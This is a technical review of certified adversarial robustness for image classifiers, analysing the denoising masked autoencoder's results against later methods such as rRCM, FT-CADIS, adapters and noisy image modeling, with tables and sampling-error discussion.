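Some classifiers can be used at several noise levels without retraining. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned their larger model only at σ = 1.0 and then smoothed it with less noise. At r = 0.5 it certified 60.4% of images, compared with 64.0% for a copy fine-tuned at σ = 0.25. Their network takes the noise level as an input. DMAE has no such input, and its accuracy falls more when σ changes. In Wu and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 test, a model fine-tuned at σ = 0.5 and smoothed at σ = 0.25 labelled 72.2% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 90.4% for one fine-tuned at σ =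 0.25.

### Sampling error on 1,000 images

If a classifier's true certified accuracy is p, its score on 1,000 random images has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / 1000 ).

The standard error for the ViT-Large at r = 0.5 is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70.9% to 76.3%. At r = 1.5 the interval is 50.6% to 56.8%. Two classifiers tested on separately drawn sets of images can differ by four points by chance.

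By that standard, the ViT-Large's 2.5-point lead over the diffusion pipeline at r = 0.5 and the ViT-Base's 3.6-point lead at r = 1.0 are inconclusive. The leads at r = 1.5 are 15.6 and 9.7 points, which are far too large to be sampling error.

Wu and colleagues write that they averaged every experiment over ten runs with different seeds. They don't say whether a new seed changed the training, the images or only the noise, and they report no measure of spread. Repetition would reduce the standard error to about half a point if each run used a fresh set of 1,000 images, but would not reduce it if the images stayed the same.

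### CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues certified the ViT-Base on all 10,000 test images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. The standard error is at most half a percentage point, so small differences in accuracy are more meaningful here than on ImageNet.

| Base classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMAE ViT-Base | 79.2% | 64.6% | 47.3% | 36.1% |
| DMAE ViT-Base, continued pre-training | 80.8% | 67.1% | 49.7% | 37.7% |
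| Diffusion model and fine-tuned vision transformer | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Boosting | 70.6% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| DRT | 70.4% | 60.2% | 50.5% | 39.8% |
| Small ResNet with Jeong and Shin's loss | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |

Continued pre-training on CIFAR-10 images raises DMAE's certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points. This moves DMAE from roughly level with the diffusion pipeline to ahead of it at all four radii.

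DMAE trails other methods in the table at the two larger radii. Boosting, an older method that combines the outputs of ten small networks, is 2.7 points ahead at r = 0.75 and 1.1 points ahead at r = 1.0. DRT is also ahead at both radii. Carlini and colleagues report 51.9% and 39.6% for the adversarially trained smoothed classifier of Salman, Yang and colleagues with extra data, which would put it ahead of DMAE at both radii too. Wu and colleagues list lower figures for that method (47.0% and 37.8%), which would put it behind DMAE at r = 0.75.

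The comparison with the small ResNet is more informative, because DMAE uses the same fine-tuning loss. The ResNet has 1.7 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the ViT-Base, and was not pre-trained on ImageNet. DMAE's certified accuracy is 12.0 points higher at r = 0.25 and 9.0 points higher at r = 0.5, but only 1.2 points higher at r = 0.75 and 0.1 points lower at r = 1.0. Certifying large radii requires heavy noise, which may leave too little of a 32×32 image for a better encoder to recognise.

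### Frozen encoders

DMAE differs from the older classifiers in several ways. It is a vision transformer, it is pretrained without labels to reconstruct masked images and remove noise, and its fine-tuning uses heavy augmentation and the consistency terms. Wu and colleagues' main evidence that denoising helps comes from linear probing, in which the encoder stays frozen.

At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the frozen DMAE ViT-Base encoder reached a certified accuracy of 45.3%, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary MAE ViT-Base released by He and colleagues. On unperturbed images, the figures were 58.7% and 32.5%. These differences show that denoising changes what the encoder learns before fine-tuning.

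Both encoders did much worse under heavier noise. At σ = 1.0 and r = 0, the frozen DMAE scored 7.6% and the frozen MAE 3.0%. After full fine-tuning, the same DMAE encoder reached 58.0% at that noise level. Linear probing understates what a masked autoencoder has learned, but usually by much less than this. On clean images, the ViT-Large of He et al. scored 73.5% with a linear layer and 84.9% after fine-tuning. So the DMAE encoder seems to learn most of its ability to handle heavy noise during fine-tuning, and an ordinary MAE can be fine-tuned in the same way.

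### An ordinary masked autoencoder with the same fine-tuning

A table in the appendix to Wu and colleagues' paper gives that comparison for the ViT-Base at σ = 0.5. They fully fine-tuned MAE and DMAE, once with plain noise augmentation and once with the consistency terms added. The table also includes the ResNet-50 results of Cohen and colleagues and of Jeong and Shin at the same noise level.

| Base classifier, σ = 0.5 | Fine-tuning or training loss | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
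|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy on noisy images | 57.0% | 46.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% |
| MAE ViT-Base | Cross-entropy on noisy images | 72.2% | 61.8% | 51.5% | 37.7% |
| DMAE ViT-Base | Cross-entropy on noisy images | 72.6% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| ResNet-50 | With consistency terms | 55.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 34.0% |
| MAE ViT-Base | With consistency terms | 72.0% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 46.2% |
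| DMAE ViT-Base | With consistency terms | 73.0% | 64.8% | 57.9% | 47.8% |
| DMAE ViT-Large | With consistency terms | 77.6% | 72.4% | 64.6% | 53.7% |

When the whole encoder is fine-tuned, the denoising objective adds between 0.4 and 2.0 points, and most of its large advantage in linear probing disappears. This makes sense because fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 1.28 million images shows the encoder 128 million noisy images.

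An ordinary MAE with the consistency terms reaches 55.9% at r = 1.0 and 46.2% at r = 1.5, higher than anything in the first table except DMAE. Wu and colleagues could have reported record results at both radii without adding noise to the pre-training.

At r = 1.5, the other changes matter much more than denoising. Replacing the ResNet-50 with an MAE ViT-Base and its pre-training and augmentation adds 8.7 points of certified accuracy with plain noise augmentation and 12.2 with the consistency terms. The consistency terms add 8.5 points to MAE and 8.1 to DMAE. Moving from the ViT-Base to the ViT-Large, which also trained for longer, adds 5.9.

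Wu and colleagues describe DMAE as consistently better than MAE, and it scores higher in all eight comparisons. However, the comparisons are not independent, because an image that a model certifies at r = 1.5 also counts as certified at every smaller radius. A model that happens to do well on this set of images will therefore tend to do well across the row.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. If both models were tested on the same 1,000 images and their results differed on 100 of them, a two-point lead would mean that DMAE did better on 60 and MAE on 40. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about one time in twenty. The benefit is probably real but small, and the experiment can't establish whether it is closer to half a point or to three.

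### Longer pre-training

Training time complicates the comparison further. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a DMAE ViT-Base checkpoint saved after 700 epochs of pre-training and compared it with the final version, saved after 1,100. The extra 400 epochs raised the twelve nonzero results by about one point on average. Ten improved, by up to 2.6 points, and two fell by less than one point each.

At σ = 0.5, the 700-epoch DMAE did no better than the ordinary MAE:

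| ViT-Base with consistency terms, σ = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 72.0% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 46.2% |
| DMAE, 700 epochs | 72.0% | 64.4% | 55.5% | 45.3% |
| DMAE, 1,100 epochs | 73.0% | 64.8% | 57.9% | 47.8% |

The MAE encoder came from a separate project, and Wu and colleagues don't say how long it was trained. If it was trained for longer than DMAE, the table understates the value of denoising. If it was trained for less time, some or all of DMAE's lead may come from the extra epochs. Training both encoders for the same number of epochs with the same settings would better isolate the effect of denoising.

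### The consistency terms

Wu and colleagues tested the fine-tuning loss on the ViT-Large at all three noise levels. The table shows certified accuracy with plain noise augmentation, then with the consistency terms.

| Noise level | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 72.6% → 73.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 69.5% → 72.4% | 59.3% → 64.6% | 45.8% → 53.7% | 0% | 0% |
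| σ = 1.0 | 57.0% → 59.0% | 49.8% → 53.0% | 42.9% → 47.9% | 35.9% → 41.5% | 21.8% → 27.5% |

At each noise level above 0.25, the gain grows with the radius. At σ = 0.5, the correct label must receive at least 84% of the votes to certify r = 0.5 and at least 99.87% to certify r = 1.5. A loss that penalises disagreement between predictions on noisy copies is most useful when nearly all of those predictions must agree, and it adds 7.9 points at r = 1.5.

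With the best noise level chosen at each radius, the consistency terms also account for between two fifths and about half of the ViT-Large DMAE's lead over the diffusion pipeline, which had no such training. With plain noise augmentation instead, the ViT-Large still beats the pipeline at every radius in the table, but at r = 3.0 its certified accuracy would fall to 21.8%, below DRT's.

### Architecture, augmentation and pre-training

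The experiments don't separate the effects of the vision transformer, the masked pre-training and the augmentation. Wu and colleagues give no results for a vision transformer trained from scratch on noisy images, or for fine-tuning without mixup, cutmix and RandAug. The ResNet-50 in the comparison had neither the transformer architecture nor the pre-training and augmentation, so MAE's lead of 8.7 to 12.2 points at r = 1.5 can only be attributed to the combination.

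Architecture may explain some of that gap. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested ordinary classifiers behind a Gaussian denoiser at σ = 0.25 and found higher certified accuracy for a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, than for a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-50. Another transformer variant, T2T-ViT-14, reached only 40.4% at the smallest radius tested, compared with 59.4% for ViT-S/16. The paper also found that a denoiser was harder to train for the ResNet, which may account for some of the ResNet's lower accuracy.

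Removing the pre-training might not be a fair test of the architecture. Lei and colleagues had difficulty training a vision transformer from scratch with Jeong and Shin's loss, and suspected that the network struggled to learn to recognise objects and predict consistently at the same time. After pre-training, fine-tuning with the same loss went smoothly. Some form of pre-training therefore seems important for DMAE's recipe, even if the noise used in pre-training adds little.

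In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a pattern similar to that in the MAE comparison, but in a different kind of network. They pre-trained ResNet-152s on labelled ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels, then trained them on noisy CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25. With the encoder frozen, noisy pre-training raised certified accuracy at r = 0.25 from 16.5% to 72.6%. When the whole network was trained, accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 72.6%.

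The results also suggest that noise in pre-training may be much more valuable to someone who wants to adapt a model with little computation than to Wu and colleagues, who fine-tuned at length on noisy images anyway. A network pre-trained on a mixture of clean and noisy images, then fine-tuned only on clean ones, reached 71.4%, compared with 10.1% for a network pre-trained and fine-tuned only on clean images.

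The choice of pre-training task can still matter after full fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues train their encoder to give similar representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with MoCo-v3, which learns to match differently altered versions of an image, and they included Gaussian noise among the alterations. After the same fine-tuning at σ = 1.0, the MoCo-v3 encoder had much lower certified accuracy at every radius. Both encoders had trained on noisy images, so the difference came from how each task used the noise. Wu and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned MAE and DMAE only at σ = 0.5, and pre-trained DMAE only at σ = 0.25. Their results therefore don't show whether the denoising objective would have had a larger effect with a wider range of noise in pre-training.

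## Later certified models compared with the denoising masked autoencoder

The Robust Representation Consistency Model (rRCM), which Lei and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, is the later certified model most similar to DMAE. Like DMAE, it is a single vision transformer pre-trained on noisy images, but it matches representations across neighbouring noise levels instead of reconstructing pixels.

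### The two pre-training losses

For each image xᵢ in a batch, Lei and colleagues draw one sample of Gaussian noise εᵢ and add it at two strengths, t and the slightly lower s. The encoder g turns the two noisy copies into vectors,

uᵢ = g(xᵢ + tεᵢ) and vᵢ = g(xᵢ + sεᵢ),

both rescaled to length 1. The consistency loss for the image is

−log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/0.2) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/0.2) ),

where j runs over all 4,096 images in the batch. The loss is low when uᵢ is much closer to vᵢ than to the vectors of the other 4,095 images, so the encoder in effect has to pick the same photograph out of a line-up. The gradient flows only through the noisier copy, which means that training pulls its vector towards the less noisy one.

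The noise strengths range from almost zero to 80, where nothing of the image is visible. The model learns to match each noise level to the one below it, so a chain of small steps connects very noisy images to clean ones. When Lei and colleagues instead matched noisy images directly with clean ones in a CIFAR-10 experiment, certified accuracy fell, and it fell further as the difference in noise grew.

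The other loss trains the encoder to match two noise-free versions of a photograph that differ in crop, colour and blurring. Without this contrastive loss, the encoder tended to learn trivial representations. One likely reason is that the two noisy copies in the first loss contain the same noise pattern, so an encoder could match them by the noise and ignore the object.

### Fine-tuning and speed

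Lei and colleagues fine-tune the encoder for 150 epochs at each of the usual three noise levels. Their loss, a variant of Jeong and Shin's, directly compares the predictions for two noisy copies of an image. They weight agreement between the copies at 10 or 20, while Wu and colleagues use 2 for DMAE, although the two agreement terms are not on quite the same scale.

The 90-million-parameter version, rRCM-B, certifies an ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies in 6 seconds on an A800, a data-centre GPU. The diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues took 3 minutes 52 seconds on the same hardware, even with a smaller classifier than the original. That measurement suggests that their figure of 1.5 seconds was for a batch of 32 images, and that certification takes minutes per photograph rather than hours.

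Most of the speed comes from running one moderate-sized network per copy, which DMAE also does. Wu and colleagues report no times, but their ViT-Base is about the size of rRCM-B and should also take about 6 seconds. Their ViT-Large has 3.5 times as many parameters and would take about 20 seconds.

### rRCM against DMAE

The largest rRCM, with 177 million parameters, certifies 64.0%, 51.2%, 40.0% and 32.6% of ImageNet images at r = 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Two years earlier, DMAE's ViT-Base reached 69.6%, 57.9%, 47.8% and 35.4% with half as many parameters. Lei and colleagues call their rRCM results state of the art, but they leave DMAE out of their tables.

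The two papers used different test images, 500 for rRCM and 1,000 for DMAE, so chance alone could separate two equally good classifiers by about five points. DMAE's leads at the first three radii (5.6, 6.7 and 7.8 points) are a little larger than that, and its lead at r = 2.0 (2.8 points) is well below it.

Differences in set-up can affect results as much as chance. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) re-ran the diffusion pipeline with the same diffusion model and a BEiT classifier of the same size, and its figures were 1.9 to 6.1 points below those that Carlini and colleagues had published. A discrepancy like this could account for most of DMAE's lead over the largest rRCM.

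It could not explain the gap between models of equal size. With 10,000 noisy copies each, DMAE's ViT-Base is ahead of rRCM-B by 7.0 points at r = 0.5, 12.7 at r = 1.0, 14.0 at r = 1.5 and 8.4 at r = 2.0.

rRCM received more training than DMAE. Lei and colleagues pre-trained it for 600,000 steps, or about 1,900 passes through ImageNet, compared with 1,100 passes at the same batch size for Wu and colleagues' DMAE ViT-Base. At each step, rRCM's encoder processes four complete versions of every image in the batch, while DMAE's processes a quarter of one. Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned for 50% longer.

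DMAE's lead after fine-tuning may come from how the fine-tuning was done. Before fine-tuning, rRCM seems to be the better encoder under heavy noise. Lei and colleagues froze rRCM-B, trained a linear layer on clean images only and tested it on noisy ones. It labelled 44.9% correctly at σ = 1.0, compared with 7.6% for DMAE's frozen ViT-Base. (If their σ refers to pixel values from −1 to 1, the DMAE figure to compare is 26.4%.) Wu and colleagues used mixup, cutmix and RandAug during fine-tuning, and Lei and colleagues mention none of them. Fine-tuning rRCM with Wu and colleagues' settings would be an easy way to test whether this difference matters.

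The two methods are closer on CIFAR-10. rRCM-B, pre-trained on CIFAR-10 alone, reaches 61.4% certified accuracy at r = 0.5 and 39.2% at r = 1.0, compared with 67.1% and 37.7% for DMAE, which was pre-trained on ImageNet as well.

### Two repairs to diffusion pipelines

Jang and colleagues kept the diffusion model and fine-tuned the classifier that follows it, using a method called FT-CADIS. Its main loss leaves out denoised copies that the classifier mislabels, which they treat as hallucinated. If the classifier mislabels every copy of a photograph, as it may early in training, the loss uses the copy with the highest score for the correct label.

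Training adds an adversarial loss to this, but only for photographs where the classifier labels every denoised copy correctly. PGD alters each copy within a small ℓ2 distance, looking for the change that moves the classifier's prediction furthest from its average over the copies. The classifier then trains on the worst case. When Jang and colleagues removed the restriction to correctly labelled photographs on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 48.1% to 11.2%, about chance level.

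On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used a ViT-Base pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. Fine-tuning trained only 0.9 million added parameters and left the original weights unchanged. Certified accuracy at r = 2.0 was 39.4%, compared with 29.5% for the original pipeline and its much larger classifier. The gain at r = 0.5 was less than one percentage point. Jang and colleagues say they beat all existing methods at every radius, but their table also omits DMAE, whose ViT-Large has higher certified accuracy at all four radii that both papers report.

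Hedayatnia and colleagues do nearly the opposite and go looking for difficult images, so that the classifier learns to cope with the diffusion model's worst errors. One training step works like this:

1. Add random noise to a photograph, denoise it in one step and compute the classification loss.
2. Trace the gradient of that loss back through the classifier and the diffusion model to the noise itself.
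3. Shift every noise value slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Denoise the photograph again with the altered noise and train the classifier on the result, keeping the original label.

The diffusion model stays fixed. Compared with fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images, the method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at r = 1.5 and from 22% to 29% at r = 3.0.

Both methods help, which is odd because Jang and colleagues discard the misclassified images that Hedayatnia and colleagues try to create. Perhaps one small shift of the noise rarely removes the object, so the original label is still right. The ImageNet evidence for the second method is also limited. With only 100 test images, the 95% confidence interval around 56% runs from about 46% to 66%, which includes the results for both DMAE's ViT-Base (47.8%) and its ViT-Large (53.7%).

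### Adapters and a second round of noise

*Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) includes DMAE in its ImageNet table. Its method freezes a vision transformer pre-trained on clean images and adds a small adapter. The adapter receives the same noisy image as the transformer and learns a correction to the transformer's representation. For a ViT-Large, this adds fewer than half a million parameters.

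The adapted ViT-Large's certified accuracy is 75.4%, 65.1% and 54.3% at r = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, which is 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points higher than that of DMAE's ViT-Large. At r = 2.0 and 3.0, it is 4.8 and 3.6 points lower. Deng and colleagues tested on only 500 images, so the leads at small radii are weak evidence that the adapted model is better there. If the figures are right, a frozen network with a tiny adapter nearly matches a model pre-trained on noisy images for 1,600 epochs.

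Their CIFAR-10 results are a reason for caution. They report 92.8% certified accuracy at r = 1.0 with a ViT-Base, compared with 37.7% for DMAE, and accuracy hardly falls as σ rises. This would be expected if they added the noise after enlarging the images to 224×224, which would make the true radii about a seventh of those reported. But their ResNet-110, which normally takes the images at their original size, also scores 65.1% at that radius, far above the 41.2% of its nearest competitor. The ImageNet figures are more plausible but need an independent check.

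The same table contains a stronger diffusion pipeline, DiffSmooth, which denoises each noisy copy, adds lighter noise to it several times and takes a vote among the results. Its certified accuracy is 77.2% at r = 0.5, compared with 73.6% for DMAE's ViT-Large, but it trails DMAE at every larger radius.

Deng and colleagues also list a ViT-Large that was pre-trained with a different self-supervised method and then trained with noise augmentation. It reached 51.8% at r = 1.0 and 17.0% at r = 3.0, while DMAE's ViT-Large, fine-tuned with plain noise augmentation, reached 59.3% and 21.8%. This suggests that network size alone does not explain DMAE's results, though the two models differ in more than their pre-training.

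### A noise level for each image

All of these systems use a fixed σ because an attacker might influence a σ chosen separately for each image. Sun and colleagues solve this problem by certifying the choice of σ as well.

Their theorem requires σ to be constant only near the image in question. Suppose the rule for choosing σ gives the same answer for every image within a distance R_σ of x, and the classifier smoothed with that σ has a certified radius of R_c at x. The prediction then cannot change for any perturbation smaller than

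min(R_σ, R_c).

Every image within the smaller of the two distances gets the same σ, so the ordinary smoothing argument applies there, whatever the rule does elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues apply randomized smoothing twice to obtain R_σ. A small network, the variance estimator, predicts which σ to use for many noisy copies of the image, and the usual formula certifies the majority vote. The classifier then takes its own majority vote on fresh copies with the chosen σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, so 1.2 for the first vote and 1.6 for the second give 1.2. Each vote gets half of the permitted failure probability, which reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one of their examples.

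On ImageNet, the estimator chose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 for the diffusion pipeline. After the classifier was fine-tuned, the system certified 60.6%, 48.0%, 33.6% and 17.0% at r = 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The paper emphasises its gains over an earlier method that also varies σ, and it does improve on that method at the first three radii. But the same pipeline with σ fixed at 0.5 and no fine-tuning certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at those radii. With σ fixed at 1.0, it certified 24.0% at r = 2.0. At each radius, one of the two fixed settings did better than the estimator, whose advantage is that a single system has some coverage at all four radii.

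### Choosing among DMAE classifiers

The theorem allows a different classifier at each noise level, so the estimator can also choose between classifiers specialised for different levels. Sun and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and found that stronger specialists gave a better overall system. DMAE is well suited to this approach in principle, because Wu and colleagues already fine-tuned a separate classifier for each σ.

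With a perfect router, a single system could match or beat the best-of-three row usually quoted for DMAE, but a realistic router might not be useful. Before any fine-tuning of the classifier, Sun and colleagues' ImageNet system fell 6.6 to 12.0 points short of the better fixed σ at each radius. If a router between the σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 versions of DMAE's ViT-Large fell short by as much, it would certify roughly 63%, 53%, 47% and 33% at r = 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. The σ = 1.0 classifier alone certifies 59.0%, 53.0%, 47.9% and 41.5%, so the router would gain about four points at r = 0.5 and lose about eight at r = 2.0.

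Training it would at least take little compute. Sun and colleagues needed about 5,400 GPU-hours to label the training set with the best σ for each ImageNet photograph, mostly because every noisy copy went through the diffusion model. At the speeds estimated above, DMAE's ViT-Large could do this labelling for all three noise levels in roughly 200 GPU-hours.

### Certificates without thousands of noisy copies

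*RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates the predictions so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. Such calibration usually guarantees the radii on average over similar images, which is weaker than Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. The calculation treats the network as linear around each image, so its reliability depends on how accurate that approximation is.

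Lipschitz networks need no noise at all. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the list of class scores by more than L·d. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains in its survey of the field, the certified ℓ2 radius is then

(F_y(x) − highest other score) / (√2·L),

where F_y(x) is the winning score. One pass through the network gives the radius, with no failure probability. The difficulty is finding a small L. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid value, but usually one so large that the radius is useless.

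The remedy is to build layers that preserve distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting features sideways. The design was scaled to between one and two billion parameters, while earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had 32 million or fewer. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* reports certified accuracy up to 8% higher at r = 1.0 than earlier Lipschitz networks. Those networks had done poorly on ImageNet, so the gain doesn't put LipNeXt ahead of smoothed classifiers. DMAE can't simply switch to this kind of certificate, because Hu and colleagues note that attention, the central operation in a vision transformer, has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

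### ImageNet results side by side

The table gives certified accuracy for the smoothed systems. Each row except the one for Dual Randomized Smoothing gives the best result from several noise levels at each radius. Times are for certifying one image on an A800. Lei and colleagues measured the two rRCM times, and the others are estimates based on their measurements.

| System | Parameters | Data beyond ImageNet | Test images | Noisy copies | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | Time |
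|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMAE ViT-Large | 304 million | None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% | 20 s |
| DMAE ViT-Base | 87 million | None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | 22.5% | 6 s |
| rRCM, largest | 177 million | None | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – | 101 s |
| rRCM-B | 90 million | None | 500 | 10,000 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% | – | 6 s |
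| Adapted ViT-Large | 305 million | None | 500 | 10,000 | 75.4% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 20 s |
| Diffusion model and BEiT | 857 million | Yes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 4 min |
| DiffSmooth | 857 million | Not given | Not given | Not given | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 5 min |
| FT-CADIS | 639 million | LAION-2B, ImageNet-12K | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | – | 4 min |
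| Covariate-shift repair | 639 million | Not given | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% | 4 min |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 883 million | Yes | Probably 500 | 10,000 per vote | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – | 6 min |

Four years after publication, DMAE's ViT-Large still has the highest score at r = 2.0. At r = 3.0, only the covariate-shift repair scores higher, by 1.5 points on 100 images. A few systems score slightly higher at smaller radii, but none of their leads clearly exceeds sampling error. DiffSmooth comes closest, leading by 3.6 points at r = 0.5, but it takes about fifteen times as long per image.

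None of the later systems in the table starts from DMAE's released weights, but some of their improvements should transfer to it. For example, Jang and colleagues' adversarial loss requires only a classifier that labels several copies of an image correctly. It could be added to DMAE's fine-tuning without a diffusion model by applying it to noisy copies instead of denoised ones.

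## Noisy image modeling and the reuse of the decoder

Wu and colleagues discard DMAE's decoder after pre-training. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the decoder and uses it to clean images before classifying them. Its pre-training, called noisy image modeling (NIM), uses Gaussian noise alone, whereas DMAE combines noise with a mask.

### Pre-training on noise alone

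You and colleagues built their main version, NIM-MAE, on the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues and kept its architecture and most of its settings. Each training image x becomes x̂ = x + σε, with ε drawn from N(0, I). The encoder f and decoder g then learn to minimise

average of D( g(f(x̂)), x ),

where D measures the error over the whole image. NIM-MAE is therefore a denoising autoencoder in the shape of a vision transformer. You and colleagues give noise levels for pixel values from 0 to 255, so their σ = 70 is 0.27 on the usual 0–1 scale and their σ = 140 is 0.55.

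With no mask, the encoder processes all 196 patches instead of 49. By a rough count of multiplications, pre-training a ViT-Base this way takes more than twice as much compute per image as pre-training an ordinary masked autoencoder.

You and colleagues argue that this objective teaches the encoder noise-invariant features, meaning that a noisy image and its clean original get nearly the same representation. Suppose some other decoder g′ could recover a clean image almost exactly from its features, so that g′(f(x)) ≈ x. Replacing x in the loss gives

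average of D( g(f(x̂)), g′(f(x)) ).

The expression now has the noisy image's features, f(x̂), on one side and the clean image's features, f(x), on the other. You et al. treat it as a distance between the two, which training reduces.

The argument has a gap, because g and g′ can be different networks. If the encoder leaves noise in the features and g removes it, the loss is low even though the features differ. The features also resist random noise much better than adversarial perturbations. Without a filter, the NIM-MAE classifier has 31.66% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, compared with 28.29% for an ordinary masked autoencoder. Under PGD, both fall below 1%.

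### Denoising with the decoder

The defence, De³, is short for "denoising by decoder for adversarial defense". It processes each test image in three steps:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise.
2. Pass the noisy image through the pre-trained encoder and decoder, which stay fixed, to get a reconstruction.
3. Classify the reconstruction with a second copy of the encoder, fine-tuned for classification.

The output is c(g(f(x + σε))), where c is the fine-tuned classifier. By a rough count, this takes 2.3 times the computation of the classifier alone.

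Reconstructions differ slightly from photographs, so You and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on reconstructions too. They drew σ uniformly between 0 and 30 for fine-tuning, far below the 70 or 140 used in their main tests. The classifier therefore receives rougher reconstructions at test time than any it was fine-tuned on.

The noise is meant to overwhelm the adversarial perturbation. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 can change each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, while noise with σ = 140 typically changes it by about 140, or 35 times as much. You et al. expected the decoder to remove the noise and the perturbation together. They also expected the attack to be harder to plan, because the attacker can't know which noise the defender will draw.

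### Why the noise level is random in pre-training

When You and colleagues pre-trained a network with a single noise level, it reconstructed images well only at about that level. Raising or lowering the test-time noise level σ reduced both clean and robust accuracy, so a defender could not trade one for the other by changing σ without retraining. That tradeoff was expected because more noise should remove more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

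They therefore repeatedly drew new values of σ during pre-training, by default from a gamma distribution (a bell-like curve restricted to positive numbers) with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15. The resulting network reconstructs images well over a wide range of σ and still works at σ = 140, which fewer than one in a thousand pre-training draws would reach.

Without the filter, a wider gamma distribution, with the same mean as the default but a standard deviation of 43, gave less robust classifiers, as did a uniform distribution from 0 to 250. With the filter, gamma distributions generally gave a better trade-off than uniform ones, and the default gave the best. Carlini and colleagues had found that diffusion models benefit from a very wide range of noise, but those models receive the noise level as an input, whereas NIM's network has to infer it from the image.

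You et al. suggest that a self-driving car could raise σ in a hostile environment and lower it elsewhere. The car would first need a way to detect whether its environment is hostile.

### Accuracy under attack

The table gives ImageNet results for a ViT-Base under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. The AutoAttack figures come from 5,000 images and the others from all 50,000 validation images.

| Pre-training | Filter at test time | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
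|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | None | 83.05% | 28.29% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| MAE | Mask 75% and refill | 44.96% | 36.38% | 11.58% | 2.58% |
| NIM-MAE | None | 82.58% | 31.66% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| NIM-MAE | De³, σ = 70 | 78.68% | 53.66% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| NIM-MAE | De³, σ = 140 | 70.69% | 53.12% | 39.82% | 33.70% |

At σ = 70, the defence lowers clean accuracy by about four points compared with an undefended MAE classifier and raises AutoAttack accuracy from zero to 23.24%. Doubling the noise to σ = 140 raises AutoAttack accuracy by another ten points but lowers clean accuracy by another eight. You et al. repeated the experiment with SimMIM, another masked pre-training method, and its noisy version reached 21.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at σ = 70 and 32.46% at σ = 140.

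Masking an image and refilling it with an ordinary masked autoencoder lowers clean accuracy by 38 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack is still only 2.58%. The 49 visible patches keep their perturbation, and the decoder must predict the rest of the image. Judging by the reported image quality, its reconstructions are off by about 23 brightness steps per value, compared with about 11 for NIM-MAE at σ = 70 and 15 at σ = 140.

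Part of the problem may be that a masked autoencoder's loss ignores the visible patches, so its decoder never learns to reproduce them. You et al. retrained it to reconstruct every patch, which improved the images and the clean accuracy, but the defence was still weaker than NIM. Fine-tuning the classifier on refilled images lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

### How hard the attacks were

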